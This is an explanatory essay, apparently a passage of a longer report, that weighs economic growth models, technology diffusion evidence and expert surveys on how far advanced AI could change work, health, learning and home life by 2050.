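The formula assumes that displaced workers do not move to other tasks, although many would. If people initially do every task, are equally good at all of them, and all move when displaced, the exponent changes from σ/(σ−1) to 1/(σ−1). Automating half of the tasks at σ = 0.5 would then multiply output by four instead of two, because twice as many people would work on each remaining task. At σ = 0.3, output would be multiplied by 2.7 instead of 1.35. Weak links still keep the gain finite, but it is much larger when an office worker can become a nurse or an electrician.

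Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Economists have more often measured how easily machines as a whole substitute for workers as a whole, which should be easier than substituting one task for another. A review of many such estimates arrives at 0.3, while individual studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. This is consistent with σ below 1, because the price of an increasingly abundant input then falls faster than its use grows.

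*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) gives the lowest well-known estimate, that AI will raise the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by less than 0.1 percentage points a year for a decade. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%, which gives a total gain of roughly 0.7%.

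Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's approach with different inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025), a table of published estimates, also lists 18% growth from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who assumed that AI becomes able to do everything people do. Acemoglu's forecast is for AI that affects a twentieth of the economy, so it is weak evidence of what advanced AI would do.

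### One model with a slow and a fast future

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to simulate the coming decades. Automation raises output, which funds more research, and the resulting ideas make it profitable to automate more tasks. In their slow scenario, machines improve as they have in American private business since 1950, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In their fast scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

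| Results in the March 2026 version | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The results have changed somewhat over time. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti put 2060 income at 19% above trend instead of 13%. In slides from May, Jones shows slightly higher growth in the slow version and 13% growth by 2040 in the fast one. These revisions don't change the main finding that growth rises slowly in one version and explodes within a few decades in the other.

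The long-run predictions are less stable. Jones and Tonetti use a number, Φ, to measure the strength of the whole loop from ideas to automation to output and back to research. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1, and settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1. In March, Φ was 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. Growth in the slow version would therefore settle at a constant rate, but a high one of about 19% a year, and only in the very long run. In January, Φ in the slow version was above 1. Small changes in the inputs determine whether growth in the slow version ever explodes, but barely affect the next 50 years.

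One of these inputs, the rate at which machines have taken over human tasks, is unusually uncertain because no historical statistics record it. Jones and Tonetti instead asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had automated them in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". Its answers imply that the automated share of private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

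Jones and Tonetti also test what happens if people must always do the last 3% of tasks. In the slow version, this makes no visible difference for 75 years. In the fast version, it prevents the explosion, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work.

### How quickly would machines have to take over?

The slow and fast versions use the same theory and the same σ, so they differ because of the speed of automation. In the model, income per person grows by roughly 0.5% a year plus x/(1−σ), where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, as long as the share of income going to machines stays stable.

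At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with under 2% in the past. For any σ between 0.2 and 0.5, the required share is still between about an eighth and a fifth. Explosive growth at anything like the past rate of automation would require σ to be close to 1.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects automation much sooner. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through the night. The blogger expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Once no weak link depended on human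 labour, σ would no longer limit growth in the way Jones describes, and new limits such as energy would take over.

The main evidence for this timetable is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and on that trend AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. This supports fast automation of work on computers. It is much weaker evidence about kindergartens and building sites, where the blogger relies on early robotics results and the expectation that the same trend will extend to physical work. Even capable machines would take time to reach most workplaces.

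*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), another reply, argues that the model leaves out ways automation could speed up. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve machines at all tasks together. But companies would have strong reasons to work on whichever tasks were holding them back, since the scarcest tasks earn the most. The model also treats AI research like any other research, so it has no separate loop in which AI improves AI.

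The same reply proposes adding "digital workers" to the model. This would change the model less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines fully replace people at any task the machines can do. Digital workers would matter only if they took over the remaining human tasks sooner than other machines would, or if their price fell faster.

A more basic problem is that all the numbers come from a period without advanced AI. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the past rate. If AI made research easier, so that doubling research effort improved technology by half a doubling instead of a third of one, Φ in the slow version would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode in that version too. Estimates of σ come from an economy in which people could always move to work that machines could not do, so they may be a poor guide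 to one where little such work remains.

Weak links are a better argument against explosive growth than against radical change. The checklist's income threshold is a quadrupling of median income in 25 years. To reach it, machines would need to take over about 3.5% to 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, assuming σ = 0.3 and that a typical person gets a proportionate share of the gains. This is about twice the past rate for private business and slightly below the 4.2% that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the computer industry. People would still do about 7% of all tasks after 25 years, compared with 19% now. Advanced AI could therefore meet the income threshold while people still did some essential work and growth stayed far below 30% a year.

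## How fast would advanced AI reach work, homes and health?

A machine that can do a task affects the economy and daily life only once people start using it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first working version to ordinary use, has often taken decades.

### From the laboratory to an ordinary day

Suppose an AI system can find tumours on scans better than any doctor. A company has to turn it into a product that works with hospitals' scanners and records, and a regulator has to approve it. Hospitals have to buy it, and doctors have to learn when to trust it. Patients still gain little if they wait two months for a scan or an operation, so hospitals also have to reorganise their work and buy more equipment. Courts and insurers have to settle who pays when the system misses a tumour, and people have to go for scans regularly. These steps can overlap, but any one of them can delay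 the benefits.

Factories' switch to electric motors shows how long reorganisation can take. According to the blogger Buteau, summarising the economic historian Paul David, replacing the old power source with an electric one produced almost no gains, because factories kept the heavy overhead shafts that drove their machines. The gains came when each machine got its own motor. Factories could then be lighter and single-storey, with machines arranged in the order the work required. Velikov, in *AI as Normal Technology*, dates the motors to the 1880s and the productivity gains to the 1920s.

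The table compares this lag with some later ones in the United States. The figures for homes, computers and phones come from the census and the Pew Research Center. Those for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a series of national surveys.

| Technology | First sold | Milestone | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
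| Electric motors in factories | 1880s | Large productivity gains, 1920s | about 40 |
| Electricity at home | 1882 | About half of homes, mid-1920s | over 40 |
| Mass-market personal computers | 1977 | Half of households, 2000 | 23 |
| Mobile phones | 1983 | 62% of adults, 2002 | 19 |
| Generative AI chatbots | 2022 | 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64, August 2026 | under 4 |

The lags have been getting shorter around the world too. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. The lag ranged from over a century for steamships to about 15 years for mobile phones and less than ten for the internet. These figures measure when a technology arrived in a country, and most people there usually had to wait longer.

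Chatbots spread quickly partly because people already owned the phones and computers needed to use them. Household robots would not have that advantage. The first and last rows of the table also measure very different milestones, since the first is reached only when factories become more productive, while the last counts anyone who uses generative AI at all.

### Many users, little reorganisation

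By the second standard, AI is still at an early stage. In August 2026, 40.5% of American workers used generative AI at work, but for only 5.3% of all working hours. Harvard University estimates that it saved 2.1% of working hours, or about two hours a week for each worker who used it. If all that time went into extra production, output per hour would be about 2% higher after nearly four years, whereas the checklist's income threshold requires growth of 5.7% a year.

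The share of people who use AI daily at work has grown slowly. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports that 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024, and 12.6% a year later. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that 13% used AI daily. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* reports that only about one in ten employees at organisations adopting AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

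*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use AI, but in most occupations and for most tasks, fewer than half of workers do. Since people doing nearly identical work differ in whether they use it, much of the delay must come from something other than limits on what AI can do.

@IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) covers a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but 89% of the executives saw no effect on productivity between 2023 and 2025, and over 90% saw none on employment. The survey ended in January 2026, so it doesn't cover firms' use of the more capable systems released since. In August, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small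 businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI and 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this gap will close slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They separate inventing new methods from developing products, deciding to adopt them, and making the wider changes needed for them to be useful. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better AI system cannot remove the many limits that lie outside it.

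Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, later added that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI could give hundreds of millions of people access to its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, almost instantly. Nearly a year later, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. As a good counterexample, the same post reports that use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think. Low use had looked like a matter of habit, but this change to the product removed the barrier.

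Software engineering is a harder test of the slow view, because AI is very good at programming and few regulations limit its use there. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased code output eightfold but software releases by only 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to bottlenecks before and after the programming, where people still decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility if it fails.

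AI could take over much of the deciding and checking as it improves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people would then decide harder questions, and that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms. The second reply is partly a recommendation, so it supports a forecast of slow change only if governments and firms follow it. A firm that could safely do without human checks would have a strong financial reason to drop them.

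Companies founded around AI could also avoid much of the delay because they would have no old routines to change, whereas a hospital or bank has to reorganise thousands of employees. They would still need customers, licences and equipment, but they might take business from established firms faster than those firms could adapt.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes an exception for a sudden break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He thinks no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, but he expects future jobs to be radically different. This slow view is therefore compatible with work passing the checklist's threshold within 25 years. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reject transformation within a few years.

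### The compressed century

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster change in medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in its first five to ten years. He wrote there that such AI could arrive as early as 2026, and later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that it could be as little as one to two years away but might take considerably longer.

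The prediction depends on how biology advances. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Since many discoveries do not depend on one another, large numbers of AI systems working as researchers could pursue them at once. They would design experiments, direct robots or people to carry them out, and analyse the results.

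Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up, and doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to follow others. Allowing for these delays makes the claim about discoveries plausible, if AI improves as much as he expects. The claim about patients' health is harder to defend, because most of the time needed to develop a drug comes after its discovery.

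The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, reported in 2021 that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from first human trial to approval in the US. Regulatory review took 1.3 of those years. Instant review would save about an eighth of the time, although simpler rules and faster recruitment could also shorten the trials. The same report found that only 7.9% of drugs entering human trials won approval. If AI doubled that share by choosing better drugs to test, twice as many would reach patients even if no trial became shorter.

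Amodei answers that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect a benefit. He points out that mRNA vaccines for COVID won approval in nine months. Their trials also moved quickly because COVID was widespread. Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases within four months, enough to show that the vaccine worked. An equally effective drug to prevent dementia in healthy 60-year-olds could still need years of testing before enough people in the comparison group became ill. Researchers could save that time if they found an early sign that reliably predicted dementia, such as a protein in the blood, but they would first have to show that changing the sign also prevents the disease.

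One of the most advanced drugs designed with AI has taken longer to test in people than to design. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung-scarring disease, and to design the molecule. The company had a candidate drug in about 18 months. Human testing began in 2021, and *Nature Medicine* published the results of a small trial of 71 patients in 2025. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. The result was encouraging, but larger trials still had to confirm it.

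If Amodei is right about the science and treatments reach most patients, 50 to 100 years of progress would add 12.5 to 25 years to life expectancy at the long-run pace of 2.5 years per decade, or 7.5 to 15 years at the slower American pace since 1970. The checklist's threshold is a gain of 15 years within 25 years, so the compressed century could meet it, but only in the more favourable cases. A ten-year delay in testing and distributing treatments would still leave time to reach the threshold.

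### Altman's gentle version

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects rapid technical progress but thinks much of daily life will stay the same. He opens his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) by declaring that the takeoff towards superintelligence has begun, yet he expects people in the 2030s to "still love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes". Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* quotes and mocks this passage. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi objects that Altman presents a good outcome as the default when the opposite is more likely.

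The continuity Altman predicts could hold even if life became radically different by the checklist's definition. South Koreans loved their families in both 1965 and 1990, though their incomes rose fivefold in between. A person could work half as much, live 15 years longer and still swim in lakes. Altman mostly predicts that human attachments will survive, and readers can infer little from that about how people will spend a working day.

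His shorter-range forecasts are easier to test. In January 2025, Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025* (RealClearBooks, 2025) revisits that prediction. Agents began doing real work, especially in programming, but the executives' survey found little effect on most companies. Altman was more accurate about what AI could do than about how soon it would affect ordinary firms.

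### Fewer openings for young workers

Employers can cut jobs without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who resign, so job seekers would be the first to notice. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), as summarised by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. Older workers saw little effect.

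Whether AI caused the fall is less certain. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but the declines were not strongly linked to employers' adoption of AI. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of American occupations had remained broadly stable. Weak demand or earlier overhiring may also have hurt young workers.

New York asks companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs. But layoff notices leave out people whom companies never hired. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off.

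Call centres offer better evidence about productivity. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved by about 30%. With a 15% gain, 13% fewer agents could handle the same number of calls. Many call-centre workers leave within a few years, so a company could make that cut without layoffs.

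### What the trials of AI tutors found

Researchers have tested AI tutors in randomised trials, which assign the tutor by lottery so that it doesn't go mostly to keener students. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in class with an instructor. The students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, usually in less time. The trial covered only two lessons, and few students are as well prepared as Harvard's.

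In a six-week after-school trial by the World Bank in Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues, 2025), pupils used a chatbot with guidance from teachers. Their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil past roughly 12% of the others. The comparison group had no after-school lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

AI can also weaken learning when it does the work for the student. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who never had AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

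One item on the checklist is whether most pupils will learn mainly from machines. These trials suggest that machines could teach some subjects well, but teachers stayed in the room in two of them, and the third lasted a few hours. Schools also look after children while their parents work, which a good tutor on a tablet does not do.

### Robots in factories and homes

Robots are common in factories, where companies installed 542,000 of them in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are arms that repeat fixed movements. Makers of humanoid robots want them to switch between jobs designed for people. One maker, Figure, reported in 2025 that its robots had loaded over 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. The robots were repeating one task in a plant designed to be predictable.

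Homes are less predictable, and have children and pets in them. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. For chores the robot had not learned, a company employee could steer it remotely, looking through its cameras. The owner would do less housework, but a human worker would still do part of it.

Manufacturing would also take time. If factories built household robots at the rate companies now install industrial ones, and sold them all in the US, reaching half of American households (about 66 million) would take about 120 years. If production doubled every two years, it would take about 11 years. Household robots could therefore become common within 25 years if they soon work well and factories expand very quickly.

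### Which delays could last

The sources of delay differ across parts of life:

| Part of life | Physics and biology | Institutions | What people may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Building robots and power stations | Licences, liability, reorganising firms | Service without a human being |
| Health | Time for a disease or side effect to appear | Approval, trial contracts, insurance | Joining trials or taking a new treatment |
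| Home | Making millions of robots that are safe around children | Safety rules and liability | A camera and a stranger's eyes indoors |
| Learning | Practice and the growth of a child's brain | Exams, curricula, childcare | Studying without a teacher's attention |
| Company | Very little | Age limits and privacy rules | Friendship with a machine |

Advanced AI could reduce some physical delays, for example by designing better factories, but a side effect that takes five years to appear would still take five years. Institutional delays vary far more. Regulators moved quickly during the pandemic, but AI as Normal Technology points out that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Past averages are therefore a poor guide to how long institutions would take in a crisis or under strong competition.

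Some customers could refuse AI indefinitely. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, but in 2025 it started hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of small firms had gained customers who wanted a person to do the work. Such preferences may weaken as machines improve and their prices fall, but they protect some jobs even where AI does the work well.

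### Changes that growth figures would miss

Among the changes that don't require faster economic growth, the cheapest would be in the company people keep. A chatbot subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, about 0.3% of US output per person, yet it could change whom someone talks to every evening. A $20,000 home robot that saved an hour of chores a day for five years would cost about $11 per hour of free time gained. Economic output does not include that free time.

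Better teaching might not appear in measured output at all, because national accounts value state schooling mainly by what it costs. A school that taught twice as much on the same budget would add nothing to measured output at first. Longer lives can even lower income per person if most of the extra years come after retirement.

Working hours could change the most. If output per hour rose by 2.8% a year, the pace Gordon found for 1920 to 1970, it would double in 25 years. People could then halve their working hours and keep the same income. That would meet the checklist's threshold for work even though output per person would not have grown.

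## What do economists, forecasters and AI researchers expect by 2050?

Slow diffusion was also the reason economists gave most often when the Forecasting Research Institute asked why very capable AI might raise growth only a little. The 2.5% and 3.5% growth forecasts used earlier come from the same survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts) and 401 members of the public.

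The survey took about eight hours on average. Respondents first estimated how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. They then forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, once based on everything they believed and again assuming a particular level of AI progress. The second kind is called a conditional forecast.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can review scientific literature as well as a good PhD student, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted even if no one was using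 it yet, but only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were more cautious, at 45%, 42% and 13%, and the public gave 41%, 41% and 18%. AI experts gave the slow scenario 38%, almost the same as economists, and the other two 62% combined. Forecasts differed far more within each group than between groups. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario 17% or less, while another quarter gave it at least 60%.

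### Forecasts for 2050

The table shows each group's median forecasts. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before 2050, and labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| United States, 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
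| Participation, all things considered (62.6% in 2025) | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Participation, rapid scenario | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, all things considered (71.2% in 2023) | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, rapid scenario | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The economists' median growth forecast in the rapid scenario is 3.5%. The paper's abstract gives about 4%, but that figure covers a wider group of experts.

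Even the 2.5% growth forecast is fairly optimistic compared with the paper's two comparable long-range forecasts of 1.3% and 1.6%. The rapid scenario has precedents in American history. Growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939.

Economists attribute roughly ten million of the lost jobs in the rapid scenario to AI. They forecast labor force participation in 2050 of 59.2% with slow AI progress and 55% with rapid progress. The estimate is the difference of 4.2 points, or about 11 million adults, rounded down in the paper.

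Respondents expect typical households to gain much less than the economy as a whole. In the rapid scenario, their growth forecasts imply an economy about 2.3 times as large by 2050, but they expect median household income to rise only about a quarter after inflation, from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000. They also expect workers' share of output to fall from 55% to 45%. Even so, workers' total income would rise by nearly 90%, so the forecasts are consistent only if the highest earners take most of the gain or the number of households grows very quickly. Respondents may instead have projected each statistic from its own past trend, without checking that the forecasts were consistent.

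This would not be a radically different life by the checklist's standards. The thresholds are a fourfold rise in income and a halving of paid hours, whereas participation would fall by about an eighth.

Economists are much less certain about the rapid scenario than these medians suggest. Their typical 80% range for growth in 2050 runs from 1% to 7%. Combining their forecasts gives about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving work.

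### Why economists expect so little growth

Economists who expected long delays pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gain. Power stations, chip factories and data centres also take years to build. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several economists doubted that a developed country could sustain growth of 10% or more, since none ever has.

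The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of this. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure if that happened.

The survey's dates may also miss some of the growth respondents expected. One economist argued that AI would raise growth most while firms were adopting it, so a boom from 2040 to 2045 could be over before the period the survey asked about. But such a boom would still leave incomes much higher in 2050, and economists' income forecasts are modest too.

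### What do they disagree about?

Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. The survey tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread:

Var(growth) = E[Var(growth | scenario)] + Var(E[growth | scenario])

The first term is the average spread of growth forecasts within a scenario. The second measures how far expected growth differs from one scenario to another. Each term can then be divided into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement between economists. For growth in 2050, the shares of the total are:

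| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the economy grows within a scenario | 75.3% | 19.4% |
| Which scenario happens | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2050 comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Their disagreements with one another are almost entirely about how AI of a given ability would affect growth. The same is true of their forecasts for 2030 and their forecasts for jobs.

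Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* expects the survey to remain the best set of estimates for some time. However, it quotes a summary that attributes the whole bottom row, about 5%, to disagreement about AI's capabilities, when nearly all of it is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

The bottom row is small partly because economists expect the rapid scenario to make little difference to growth. If a scenario has probability p and raises expected growth by d points, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. With p at 14%, the published figures imply d is about 1.4 points. If economists expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, the bottom row would make up about three-quarters of the total.

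The scenarios also stop at 2030. Suppose two economists both expect rapid progress until then, but one thinks AI will stall in 2031 and the other thinks it will keep improving for 20 years. Their forecasts for 2050 would differ because they disagree about AI, but the method would count this as disagreement about economics. This is a serious weakness in the result for 2050, but it matters much less for 2030, where the result was similar. Cunningham's explanation therefore still fits the short-term forecasts poorly.

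### Objections from a participant

Bayesian Investor, a blogger and superforecaster who took part, was shocked by the other answers (*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, 2026). On equivalent questions in a related survey, the blogger gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and the slow one 3%, and forecast economic growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times as large.

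The blogger expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s under both moderate and rapid progress, so the state of AI in 2030 hardly affected the forecast for 2050. The blogger also doubted that, over such a long period, how capable AI becomes can be separated from how widely it is adopted, because capable AI could create and run new companies that avoid the usual delays in adoption.

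Another objection is that the respondents may not be representative. The organisers listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, but only 30 of them completed the survey. Those who expect the greatest change may have been the least willing to spend a working day on it. Only two of the final 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists. The organisers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region but could not adjust for opinions about AI.

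The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that respondents may have relied too heavily on the past, because the survey displayed historical data prominently. Its other panel of experts gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026 but made similar economic forecasts. Better AI may therefore not change economists' forecasts until its effects appear in economic statistics.

### The rapid scenario and AI in late 2026

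AI has improved a great deal since the survey closed, though very unevenly. The rapid scenario's main requirements compare with AI in late 2026 as follows:

- AI researchers should compress years of work into months or days. This has happened in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, notes that an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that another had solved ten major open problems by the summer. Sciences that depend on slow experiments have not sped up in this way.
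- AI should surpass all freelance software engineers. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) gives results from a test using freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI did about 40% of them acceptably, compared with under 2% a year earlier. It is particularly good at programming, but people still choose and check much of the work.
- It should surpass customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn.
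- It should run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive. At Anthropic, AI led about a quarter of research and development in August, but under human supervision.
- It should write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contracts. A convincing test would need a jury that did not know which books AI had written.
- Robots should work in any home or factory, and do nearly every task there faster than people. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. Even that would fall far short of the requirement.

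AI has therefore met the research requirement in one field four years early, while robots remain far behind. The survey asked which scenario would fit best overall, so superhuman mathematics alongside clumsy robots might still count as moderate progress. Respondents whose forecasts differed from the written scenarios most often expected this kind of imbalance.

### Individual forecasts from late 2026

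Several prominent people in AI expect much faster change than the survey's medians. Their forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single agreed definition.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI within two to three years | None given |
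| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | September 2026 | "Minimal AGI" by 2028 | 50% |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | None given |
| Ege Erdil, researcher at Google DeepMind | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion within about three years | 10–20% |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation by 2040 | 50% |
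| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion within about three years | Over 50% |

Hassabis sets the most demanding standard. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his January definition of AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics. He also required human physical skills, and thought AGI was five to ten years away. By May he expected it in about 2030. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) gives his October estimate as 2028 or 2029, which made his earliest date about three years sooner than in January.

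Hassabis runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in people expecting a lot from it. He has also acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, agrees with the January definition and expects no AGI this decade.

Legg's minimal AGI is a much lower bar. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes it as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after that. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says he was still comfortable with the 50% estimate in September, when he was launching an institute to promote discussion of AGI. Like Hassabis, Legg would benefit if customers and investors believed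 him.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. AI can improve quickly at mathematics because a computer can check a proof, and Patel argues that AI research is similar because companies can measure whether a new method makes a model better. He also argues that these companies need fewer new theories than mathematicians do. He has less direct financial interest than the founders of an AI company, although one of his podcast's sponsors sells tools for AI agents.

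Patel's other evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. It also summarises the sceptics' case. Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, while Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each further gain requires more resources.

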